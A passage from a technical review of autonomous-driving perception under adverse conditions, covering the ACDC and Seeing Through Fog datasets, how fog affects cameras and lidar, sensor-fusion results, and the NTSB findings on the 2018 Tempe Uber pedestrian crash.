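- false invalids (FI), which show a person and which the network marks as invalid although the annotators could identify them.

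UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

If the network never outputs "invalid", TI and FI are zero and the formula is the same as for ordinary IoU.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels. Headlights show the legs, which cover 60 of them. The other 40 are too dark for an annotator to identify without the extra material, so the mask marks them as invalid. The example has no false positives.

| Network's output | TP | TI | FN | FI | UIoU |
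|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs "person", dark part "building" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Legs "person", dark part "invalid" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Everything "invalid" | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% |
| Everything "person" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The third row shows why a network can't get a good score by marking everything as invalid. The second and fourth rows show a drawback for safety, since the score is the same whether the network identifies the dark part of the pedestrian or marks it as invalid. A planner could still respond to an "invalid" region by slowing the car down, but a high UIoU doesn't prove that the network detects people in the dark.

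Most networks don't have an "invalid" output. They do give a confidence for each pixel, so researchers can set a threshold and treat every pixel below it as invalid. If the confidence is lower on all the invalid pixels than on all the valid ones, and the network misclassifies at least one invalid pixel, some threshold is certain to raise the score. *ACDC* averages the UIoU over many thresholds, with these results for the network DeepLabv3+:

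| Source of confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Network's own confidence | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Annotators' masks | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

Knowing exactly which pixels are invalid would add eight points at night but only 1.5 in rain or snow. Using the network's own confidence to identify them adds nothing, partly because the results are averaged over thresholds, and the strictest thresholds wrongly mark as invalid many pixels that the network labelled correctly with moderate confidence. On Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues improved results by marking selected pixels as invalid. But a car has to run with a threshold chosen in advance, and the ACDC results suggest that these networks' confidence values are a poor basis for choosing one.

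### What the 2021 experiments found

The original experiments used older networks, so their scores are out of date. The experiments still give the clearest comparison of the four conditions because the team tested the same networks under each.

| Network and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes only | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
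| DeepLabv3+, one network per condition | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, one network for all four | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes only | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet, one network per condition | 70.8 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| HRNet, one network for all four | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

The last column pools the pixels from all four conditions before computing the score, so it isn't the average of the other columns.

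HRNet trained on Cityscapes scored 80.4 on that dataset but 20.6 on ACDC's night images. Both datasets come from central Europe, so a change of scenery probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The cameras differed, but the camera for ACDC's night images was outside the windscreen, so the glass can't explain why the night score was the lowest.

Mean IoU is a poor guide to how well a network recognises people at night. RefineNet, another network trained on Cityscapes, had a mean IoU of 52.6 in rain but 29.0 at night. Its score for sky fell from 96.6 to 0.1, probably because Cityscapes contains no dark skies, and that class alone accounts for five of the 24 points lost from the mean. The score for cars fell from 80.5 to 57.4, but the score for people fell only from 44.2 to 40.8. That small drop is less reassuring than it looks, because the score covers only pedestrians whom the annotators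 managed to find.

Training on ACDC's own labels raised every score in the table by at least 23 points. Night scores rose the most, by 34 to 45 points, but night remained the hardest condition for every network. The scarcity of night images therefore explains much, but not all, of the loss from day to night. Some of the rest must occur because night images contain less information.

A single network trained on all four conditions generally beat four specialists trained on one condition each, even when every image went to the right specialist. HRNet gained the most, at four points overall. The single network learned from 1,600 images and each specialist from about 400, so the comparison doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. Either way, a team with a fixed collection of images would generally do better to train one network on all of them.

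The team also tested each DeepLabv3+ specialist on the conditions it hadn't trained on. The night specialist scored 58.5 in fog, 55.6 in rain and 49.6 in snow, while the other three scored only 38 to 46 at night. *ACDC* concludes that what a network learns from night images transfers better to other conditions than the reverse. That comparison ignores that night is harder even for the night specialist. In fog, the night specialist reaches 85% of the fog specialist's score, while at night the fog specialist reaches 69% of the night specialist's score. The advantage disappears between night and rain, where the night specialist reaches 76% of the rain specialist's score in rain and the rain specialist reaches 78% of the night specialist's score at night. Night images seem to be good training for fog, but the broader claim is weak.

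Adding the adverse images did not lower the clear-weather score. HRNet trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, slightly better than with Cityscapes alone, and 74.8 on ACDC. Dark images did lower the daytime score slightly in Yu and colleagues' BDD100K test, but there each one replaced a daytime image, whereas the ACDC images were added to the Cityscapes ones.

### Adapting a network without new labels

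Labelling dark images is expensive, so many researchers try to do without those labels. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network learns from labelled images of one kind, such as those in Cityscapes, and unlabelled images of another, such as those in ACDC's training set.

Adapting networks with large sets of unlabelled images worked badly in 2021. The older network DeepLabv2 scored 38.0 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes alone. Most of the eight adaptation methods tested with it brought no improvement, and the best raised the score to 45.7. Training on just 100 labelled ACDC images did better, at 47.1, and training on all 1,600 gave 55.3.

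Paired images made adaptation more effective. The 2019 Dark Zurich method, GCMA, takes a network trained on daytime images and adapts it first to twilight and then to night. At each stage the network trains on Cityscapes images that software has restyled to look darker, and on real images provisionally labelled with its own predictions. For the twilight images, the method corrects those predictions using the network's usually more accurate output for the matching daytime image. It gives the daytime output less weight where a vehicle or person appears in one image but not the other.

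GCMA raised RefineNet's night score on ACDC from 29.0 to 42.9 without using night labels. Training on ACDC's labels gave 55.5, so GCMA closed about half of the gap. It also improved the scores in rain and snow, although Dark Zurich was collected to show darkness. Sakaridis and colleagues replaced GCMA in 2020 with a version that aligns the paired images more precisely, but the new version scored only 40.8 on ACDC's night images.

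### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Adaptation has improved since then. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, list the scores of successive methods on ACDC's test images, with 55.4 for a method published in 2022, 70.4 for one in 2023 and 73.8 for one in 2025. Their own method scores 75.7 without training on any ACDC labels, slightly above the 75.0 that HRNet scored in 2021 after training on all of them.

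Much of the latest gain comes from pretraining. Li and colleagues started from DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled web images. They added a training step that copies patches the network classifies with high confidence, such as dry-looking road, over low-confidence patches of the same class, and then trains the network to make the same predictions for both versions of the image. With this step, their method scored 1.3 to 2.0 points higher than an earlier method using the same pretrained model. They also used ACDC's labelled validation images to choose settings, so the result still depended partly on labels.

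The new method scores slightly higher than the 2021 HRNet for people (77.2 against 75.5) but much lower for sky (77.4 against 96.1). Li and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to fog and snow. They suspect that the method is less effective in severe darkness, where sky and trees are hard to tell apart, and their results on Dark Zurich gave them the same impression.

Networks trained on ACDC's labels have also come to need less computation to run. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes an efficient network trained first on artificial bad weather and then on ACDC's labels. It scores 75.07, about the same as HRNet, and still performs worst at night.

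The drop in score without adaptation has also shrunk. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports a model that scores 81.86 on Cityscapes and 61.85 on ACDC. That 20-point drop is still large, but it is less than half that of HRNet, which fell to 35.3 from almost the same Cityscapes score. Adapting the newer model on unlabelled ACDC images raised its ACDC score to 66.08.

ACDC scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers test their models on the 2,000 test images and others on the 406 validation images. *Causal-Tune* (2025), which adapts the model DINOv2, uses the validation images. Researchers also still use ACDC to test networks that have never trained on bad weather. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) does this with a method that combines DINOv2 with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

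### The limits of four thousand images

ACDC has only about 400 training images and 500 test images per condition, which is too few for the rarer classes. The DeepLabv3+ night specialist scored 8.3 for trucks at night, while the rain specialist scored 67.7 for trucks in rain. Darkness is unlikely to explain all of that difference, because the night specialist scored 85.0 for cars. The night images probably contained too few trucks for the model to learn from or to give a stable score.

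All the recordings come from Switzerland. This helps researchers separate the effect of weather from the effect of place when they compare ACDC with Cityscapes, but good scores may not carry over to an unlit American highway or a crowded street in Mumbai. Most of the weather was probably moderate, since someone had to drive in it and annotators could identify 85% of the pixels without help, which would be impossible in dense fog.

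ACDC sorts its images into night, fog, rain and snow, and has no category for rain at night. Most American pedestrians killed in rain die in the dark, so this combination deserves its own test.

ACDC's labels cover single images rather than sequences, so they can't show whether a network that missed a pedestrian in one frame detected the same person half a second later, in time to brake. The labels also don't describe behaviour. Someone waiting at the kerb and someone stepping out in front of the car are both labelled "person", so a network could score well without any jaywalkers in its training data.

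## Seeing Through Fog: recording fog, snow and rain with several sensors

ACDC's images come from ordinary cameras, and annotators could identify most of what they showed. Seeing Through Fog covers denser fog than ACDC and records it with several kinds of sensor at once, so researchers can compare how the same fog affects each one. Engineers at Mercedes-Benz built the dataset with Ulm University, Princeton University and the company Algolux. Alpamayo 1.5 misread traffic lights on this dataset.

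### Four weeks of northern winter

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) describes two drives of two weeks each, in February and December 2019, through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The car covered 10,000 km and recorded 1.4 million frames at ten per second. Those frames span 39 hours, too short to drive 10,000 km at any realistic speed, so the team must have recorded only part of the way. Annotators labelled every hundredth frame.

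| Condition | Labelled road frames | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | about 5,500 | 48% |
| Light fog | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Dense fog | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Snow or rain | about 4,000 | 35% |

Only 181 of BDD100K's 100,000 images show fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog is present during 0.01% of typical driving in North America. Their own dense fog frames, at ten seconds per labelled frame, cover a little under three hours. At the estimated rate, a fleet driving at random would need about 28,000 hours to encounter that much. The researchers avoided nearly all of that driving by choosing the right region and season. The frames are less varied than their number suggests, because two frames taken ten seconds apart can show the same road and the same car in front.

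The test car carried these sensors:

- two colour cameras side by side, which give depth by comparing their views;
- two lidars on the roof, which can record both the strongest and the last return from each pulse;
- a radar with a range of 200 m;
- a gated camera, which fires a flash of infrared laser light and opens its shutter after a short delay, so that it misses most of the light nearby droplets scatter back;
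- a thermal camera, which records heat.

A weather station logged temperature, wind and humidity, and another instrument measured road friction. Princeton Computational Imaging, the laboratory that hosts the dataset's code, says the recordings also include wiper state and vehicle speed.

Annotators called fog light when they judged visibility to be below 1 km, and dense below 100 m. The car's listed instruments include no visibility meter, so these are estimates by eye. When fog came with rain or snow, annotators tagged the frame as rainy or snowy, so the last row of the table includes some fog. They drew boxes around cars, large vehicles, pedestrians and vehicles that people ride, such as bicycles. When they could not tell a vehicle from a pedestrian, they used the label "obstacle", which marks the uncertainty much as ACDC's invalid mask does.

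The dataset also has 1,500 labelled frames from a fog chamber, a building where technicians can hold fog at a chosen density. The team recorded there in day and night lighting at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m.

### What fog does to light

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. In uniform fog, the fraction of light that survives a distance *d* is

t = exp(−βd)

where *β* is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog. If *d* is in metres, *β* is per metre. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses this fraction in the standard model of a foggy photograph:

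I = J·t + L·(1 − t)

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, *J* is the brightness it would record in clear air, and *L* is the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that droplets scatter towards the camera. As the distance to an object grows, the light from the object fades and scattered daylight replaces it.

If *β* is 0.06 per metre, *t* at 50 m is exp(−3), or about 5%. Meteorological visibility is the distance at which *t* falls to this level, so visibility in this fog is about 50 m. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, a dark coat has a brightness of 20 in clear air, the hedge behind it 60, and the fog 200. At 50 m the camera records 191 for the coat and 193 for the hedge. The difference between them has shrunk from 40 to 2, which is about the size of ordinary sensor noise.

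Fog affects lidar more because the lidar's light crosses it twice. The fraction of light that survives the fog is exp(−2βd), which at 50 m is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. For an object at 25 m it is 5%, the same as for light reaching a camera from 50 m. The pulse also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air.

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) measured how fog affected four lidars in a chamber at Clermont-Ferrand, France. Someone carried reflective panels away from the sensors until the last lidar point on them vanished. With visibility below 40 m, this happened at well under 25 m, even for a panel that reflected 90% of the light. The panels were wet and faced the lidar squarely, so most real objects would disappear sooner. A range of 25 m is just enough to stop from about 50 km/h on a wet road, assuming half a second's delay and braking at 5 m/s², and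 is far too short at motorway speed.

Changing the laser's wavelength would not restore much of this range. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter cite experiments in which fog weakened light of all wavelengths between 600 and 1,500 nanometres about equally once visibility fell below 500 m. Radar waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little scattering.

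The camera model assumes that the fog is equally bright everywhere, which is roughly true by day. At night the car's headlights light the nearest fog most strongly, so the glow depends on where the beams point. The model is therefore of little use for estimating how visible a pedestrian would be to the camera on an unlit road in fog.

### False points, spray and blocked lenses

Fog also makes lidar record objects that do not exist. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) explains this by splitting the returning signal in two. A solid object gives a sharp peak, which the fog weakens by a factor of exp(−2βd). Droplets give a second, more spread-out peak close to the sensor. The lidar normally reports the distance of the strongest peak. This distance is right if a wall stands nearby, because the wall's peak is higher, but if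 the nearest object is far away, the droplets' peak can be higher and the lidar places a point in empty air.

In one scene from Seeing Through Fog, there were hardly any false points on the left of the road, where a hill reflected the pulses. On the right, where open ground lay behind the guardrail, false points filled the air in a half circle. A distant car in fog can therefore disappear from the data because its return weakens and a false point nearer the sensor replaces it.

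Because the droplets lie in front of the object, using the last return instead of the strongest removes some of these points, but not all. *Fog-FWL* (2026) keeps the whole returning signal rather than a few peaks. It found that conventional peak detection discards most returns from objects in dense fog, so some of the missing information does reach the sensor. The dataset does not yet cover natural fog, and the paper does not report how much better a detector performs with the full signal.

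Snowflakes and raindrops are larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so they produce scattered false points and hide parts of the objects behind them. In WADS-3D, a lidar dataset from northern Michigan, snowflakes account for 9% of the points in an average frame and 28% in the worst.

Some effects depend on what is on the road rather than in the air. Tyres throw up spray behind a vehicle on a wet road, even after the rain has stopped. Lidar can record the spray as a solid surface just behind the vehicle, and a following car may brake for it. A centimetre of snow on the ground hides lane markings from both cameras, which detect the paint by its brightness, and lidar, which detects it by how strongly it reflects. The car then has to work out its lane from a map, the kerbs or the tracks of other vehicles.

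Ice, mud and slush can also cover the sensor itself. Unlike fog, rain or falling snow, this affects near and far objects alike and can last until someone cleans the sensor.

Radar is least affected by all of this but gives much less detail. The test car's radar could separate directions one degree apart, which is 87 cm at a distance of 50 m, wider than a person. The car's colour cameras had about 48 pixels per degree, so one pixel covered less than 2 cm at that distance.

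### Trained in clear weather, tested in fog

Bijelic and colleagues wanted a detector that works in fog without having trained on any. They trained only on clear-weather frames, including some from night drives, and tested on frames from other places in all four conditions.

The network in Seeing Through Fog has a branch for each of four sensors: colour camera, gated camera, lidar and radar. The branches exchange information at several stages. The network weights each exchange by local entropy, a measure of how varied the values are in a small patch of the sensor's data. A patch of blank fog has low entropy, so the network can give it less weight. During training, the team also switched sensors off at random, with a probability of one half, so the network also trained on incomplete sensor data.

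Seeing Through Fog compares this network with single-sensor detectors and with simpler ways of combining the same four sensors. The scores are average precision for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Sensors and design | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
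| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, combined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All four, combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, repeated exchange | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| All four, exchange weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Lidar's score fell by more than half in dense fog. The two simple sensor combinations had learned in clear weather to rely on the lidar, and in dense fog they scored nine or ten points lower than the colour camera alone. The entropy-weighted network used the same sensors but scored at least 12 points higher than either combination, and its score fell only four points between clear weather and dense fog.

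This is good evidence that the design of a network can replace some rare training data. How much it replaces is unknown, because the team did not train the same network on fog for comparison. They also tested two domain adaptation methods that had access to images of bad weather. In dense fog these scored 77.0 and 78.1, no better than the camera detector trained only on clear weather. In the ACDC experiments, most adaptation methods of that period achieved little, so the network's advantage over these two is weaker evidence than it seems.

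The camera's score rose in fog, which is the most surprising result in the table. Bijelic and colleagues warn that the scenes differ between conditions. For example, drivers leave larger gaps on icy roads, so fewer cars are hidden behind others. The labels may also have raised the score. Annotators worked from colour and gated images, so a car visible in neither may have no box, and a detector isn't penalised for missing it. The result is therefore weak support for relying on cameras alone, as Tesla does.

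The gated camera scored below the ordinary camera in every condition, although in theory it is the sensor best suited to fog. It may still have helped the combined network, but the published comparison doesn't include a version of that network without it. The comparison also leaves out pedestrians, who are smaller than cars and return fewer lidar points.

### Newer tests on real weather

K-Radar is a Korean dataset with cameras, lidar and 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used it to study when a camera improves a detector that already has lidar and radar. They sorted the 58 recorded sequences by the condition of the camera images. Of these, 21 were clean, 28 were partly obscured by snow, rain or fog, and 9 were so badly obscured that no object was visible. They then added a camera to two existing networks, L4DR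 and 3D-LRF, and measured average precision for cars, judged by position on the ground.

| Network | Clean image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added simply | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added with RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added simply | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
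| 3D-LRF, camera added with RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Adding a camera through simple fusion raised scores only when the camera's view was clear. An obscured view lowered them, and 3D-LRF lost 13 points when the image was fully obscured. Simple fusion failed in a similar way in Seeing Through Fog, but here the misleading data comes from the camera. RAF prevents most of this loss by using a map of how reliable each part of the image is. When the image is fully obscured, RAF can at best ignore the camera, so it scores about the same as it would without one.

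The reliability map works only because the network trained on obscured images. Park and colleagues labelled each image as clean, mixed or noisy and used those labels to teach the network to recognise bad patches. When they left the labels out and let the network learn its own weights, L4DR's overall score fell from 82.0 to 76.4, below its score with a camera and no reliability map. This shows that a good design may itself need examples of rare conditions, though the experiment does not repeat the clear-only test of 2019, because all these networks trained on K-Radar's bad weather. Entropy needs no examples of rare conditions, but it may be a poor guide when the fault has its own texture, as drops on a lens do.

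Adding sensors still improved results. CRN, a camera and radar network, scored 41.5 overall on K-Radar, and 66.4 when Park and colleagues added lidar. The gain was smaller in heavy snow, from 40.4 to 49.1. Even the best overall network, L4DR with RAF, scored only 60.4 in heavy snow, compared with 82.0 in normal weather.

*FogDrive* (2026) found that adding radar to a camera and lidar detector raised the score at every density of simulated fog, but least in dense fog. The simulated radar faced only forwards, covered 43% of the labelled objects in range, and did not measure how strongly each object reflects. A real radar might do better, so the natural expectation that radar helps most in the thickest fog should be tested on the road rather than dropped.

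These results suggest a way to decide between better sensors and more data. If the signal from a pedestrian reaches the sensor but the network misinterprets it, more examples should help. The same applies to a network that mistakes spray for a wall. If fog has absorbed or scattered nearly all of the signal, more training on that sensor's data cannot recover it, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. A lidar whose pulse keeps 0.25% of its strength is close to this case. The case for better sensors is therefore strongest in dense fog, though engineers still need recordings of real fog to test whether a new sensor works.

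### Why "rain: yes" is too coarse a label

Suppose two recordings are tagged "dense fog", one with 90 m visibility and the other with 30 m. A lidar pulse reflected off a car 30 m away keeps about 14% of its strength in the first and 0.25% in the second, a more than fiftyfold difference. A detector could work well in one and fail in the other, and its average score for "dense fog" would depend mostly on how many frames of each the team recorded.

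Results on K-Radar illustrate the problem with such tags. L4DR, which uses no camera, scored 76.8 in normal weather and 89.7 in fog. Fog cannot have made lidar work better, so the foggy sequences must have differed in some other way, perhaps with closer cars or emptier roads. The weather tags did not capture how much was visible in the images, so Park and colleagues sorted the images by that.

Even more oddly, Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detectors got better at detecting cars as snow grew heavier. They ran five detectors, all trained on KITTI's clear weather, on 4,100 frames from WADS-3D, and sorted the frames by how many points a filter identified as falling flakes. Car detection also improved with heavier snow on CADC, a Canadian winter dataset, after they retrained the detectors for its different lidar.

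Removing the flakes from the WADS-3D data raised average precision by 6.7% on average, which suggests that they had made detection worse, though removing them made almost no difference on CADC. But the cars in the heavier snow also returned more lidar points, and the number of points on a car predicted detection far better than the amount of snow in the air. Yang and Bos think that snow settling on a car makes it bulkier and covers shiny paint, which can deflect a pulse away, with a matt white surface that reflects it back. Flakes falling close to a car might also be mistaken for part of it, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trend remained after the flakes were removed.

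Yang and Bos establish that a score for "heavy snow" can be high because the cars in those frames were easy to detect. Their evidence does not show that snow is good for lidar, since they compare light snow with heavy snow, without clear-weather drives on the same roads, and cover only cars. Pedestrians, unlike cars, do not collect a thick layer of snow, and Yang and Bos leave them to future work.

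*Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions* (2024) reported that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow. Yang and Bos object that this earlier analysis pooled the CADC, WADS, Boreas and RADIATE datasets, which use different lidars. Differences between sensors could therefore be mistaken for effects of snow.

These datasets suit different purposes. CADC supplies 7,000 lidar frames of Canadian winter driving. Boreas repeats a route in Toronto through the seasons, and Ithaca365 does the same around Ithaca in New York State, so researchers can compare different weather on the same streets. ACDC's partner images also allow this comparison. RADIATE focuses on radar images in bad weather, which is useful because most older datasets lack radar. Researchers using any of these designs still need to measure the weather itself, because two snowy drives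 on the same street can differ as much as two drives in fog.

Controlled tests come closest to doing this. Princeton's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* includes a benchmark for measuring depth, with four staged street scenes by day and night. The fog is set at 17 visibilities, from 20 to 100 m in steps of 5 m, so a team can find the visibility at which a method fails. The rain has only two levels, light and heavy. Specifying rainfall in millimetres per hour would allow the same kind of test for rain.

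Visibility alone does not fully describe how fog affects lidar, because droplet size also matters. In the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, at a visibility of about 13 m, all four lidars did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones. In thinner fog the difference vanished or reversed. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) also found in simulation that droplet size matters in dense fog, while visibility alone is a fair approximation in moderate fog. For most driving data, a visibility reading would be much better than a tag, and droplet size is worth measuring mainly in chambers.

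A useful record would replace each tag with several measurements.

| Common tag | What to record instead |
|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility in metres, from an instrument |
| Rain | Rainfall in millimetres per hour, water on the road, spray from other vehicles |
| Snow | Rate of snowfall, depth on the road, whether lane markings are visible, snow on other vehicles |
| Any bad weather | Share of each sensor's view that is blocked |
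| Any labelled object | Distance and number of lidar points |

The last row needs no new equipment, because labelled lidar data already contain both numbers. A team can use them to compare cars at the same distance in light and heavy snow, and see whether a better score comes from the detector or from cars that were easier to detect.

Weather readings have to come from the car or very near it. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so a weather station ten kilometres away could record a dry hour while the car drove through a downpour. Where a visibility meter or rain sensor costs too much, wiper speed is a rough substitute that many cars already log. It rises with spray as well as rain, so it indicates fairly well that water is reaching the windscreen but is a poor measure of rainfall.

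## Jaywalking and sudden lane changes: the 2018 Tempe crash and datasets of unusual behaviour

Fog and darkness can stop a sensor from detecting a pedestrian, while unusual behaviour can make a car wrongly predict where a pedestrian will go even after detecting them. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

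The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

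### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car was driving itself north at 71 km/h in the right-hand lane. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted movement. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and gave vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles a goal suited to their class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. If the object's class changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

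| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
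| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it had only one position for her. Calculating a velocity takes at least two, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane, although she was walking towards it the whole time. The software planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

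Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had capped its automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. When avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when this second began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to soften an impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

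Removing the one-second delay would have made little difference on its own. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. The car would have needed a better prediction several seconds earlier to be able to stop comfortably.

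### An assumption that more recordings would not have removed

The NTSB found that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could classify someone as a pedestrian anywhere, not only at crosswalks, but it could assign them the goal of crossing only if a crosswalk was nearby. Without that goal, it could still predict that they would cross if it kept the pedestrian classification long enough to measure their velocity.

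The NTSB is less clear about why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In one passage it blames the lack of a crosswalk, and in another it says that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The second explanation fits better with how the software worked. The software may also have had trouble telling a person pushing a bicycle from a cyclist.

Uber had plenty of recordings from this road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or some 900,000 km if each trip was a full loop. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road away from crosswalks. The company therefore knew about jaywalking and expected its operators to handle it.

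More examples of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification steadier, but Uber would still have had to notice and rewrite the rules that discarded an object's earlier positions and assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians at crosswalks. It could have tested these rules on recordings by collecting its encounters with jaywalkers and checking how often the predicted path crossed the car's lane.

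After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left, which prevented the collision. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because several parts of the software had changed at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

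A system that learns its predictions from recordings can pick up the same assumption without anyone programming it in. If nearly everyone who crosses in the training data does so at a crosswalk, the network may learn to predict that people elsewhere will stay on the pavement. In that case, more varied data would directly address the problem.

### The operator, the company and the light

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding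 in time to prevent the crash.

People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards against this. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, and it had no safety division. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, partly because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies.

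Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, so it did not need to predict her path five seconds ahead. In the successful runs, braking delayed the car enough for her to walk clear.

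The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor, along with the woman's decision, possibly affected by methamphetamine, to cross in front of an approaching car. The crash is therefore a poor example of a death caused by scarce data alone. The failed predictions were dangerous because neither the operator nor anything else in the car was ready to compensate for them.

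Darkness played a smaller part than the video suggests. In recordings from the dashboard camera and the driving system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, police tested the view at the same hour with an officer in similar dark clothing, whom the officer driving the car could see from 194 metres. The driver was moving at 8 km/h and knew what to look for, so this distance overstates what an ordinary driver would have seen, but the street lamps clearly gave more light than the video shows. An annotator working only from this video would have started labelling the woman more than three seconds after the radar detected her, missing the seconds that are most useful in a dataset for predicting crossings.

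### JAAD and PIE: recording the moments before a crossing

Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) and Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) are the usual datasets for training a network to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) still uses them to compare methods. Typically, a network receives about half a second of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will start crossing one or two seconds later.

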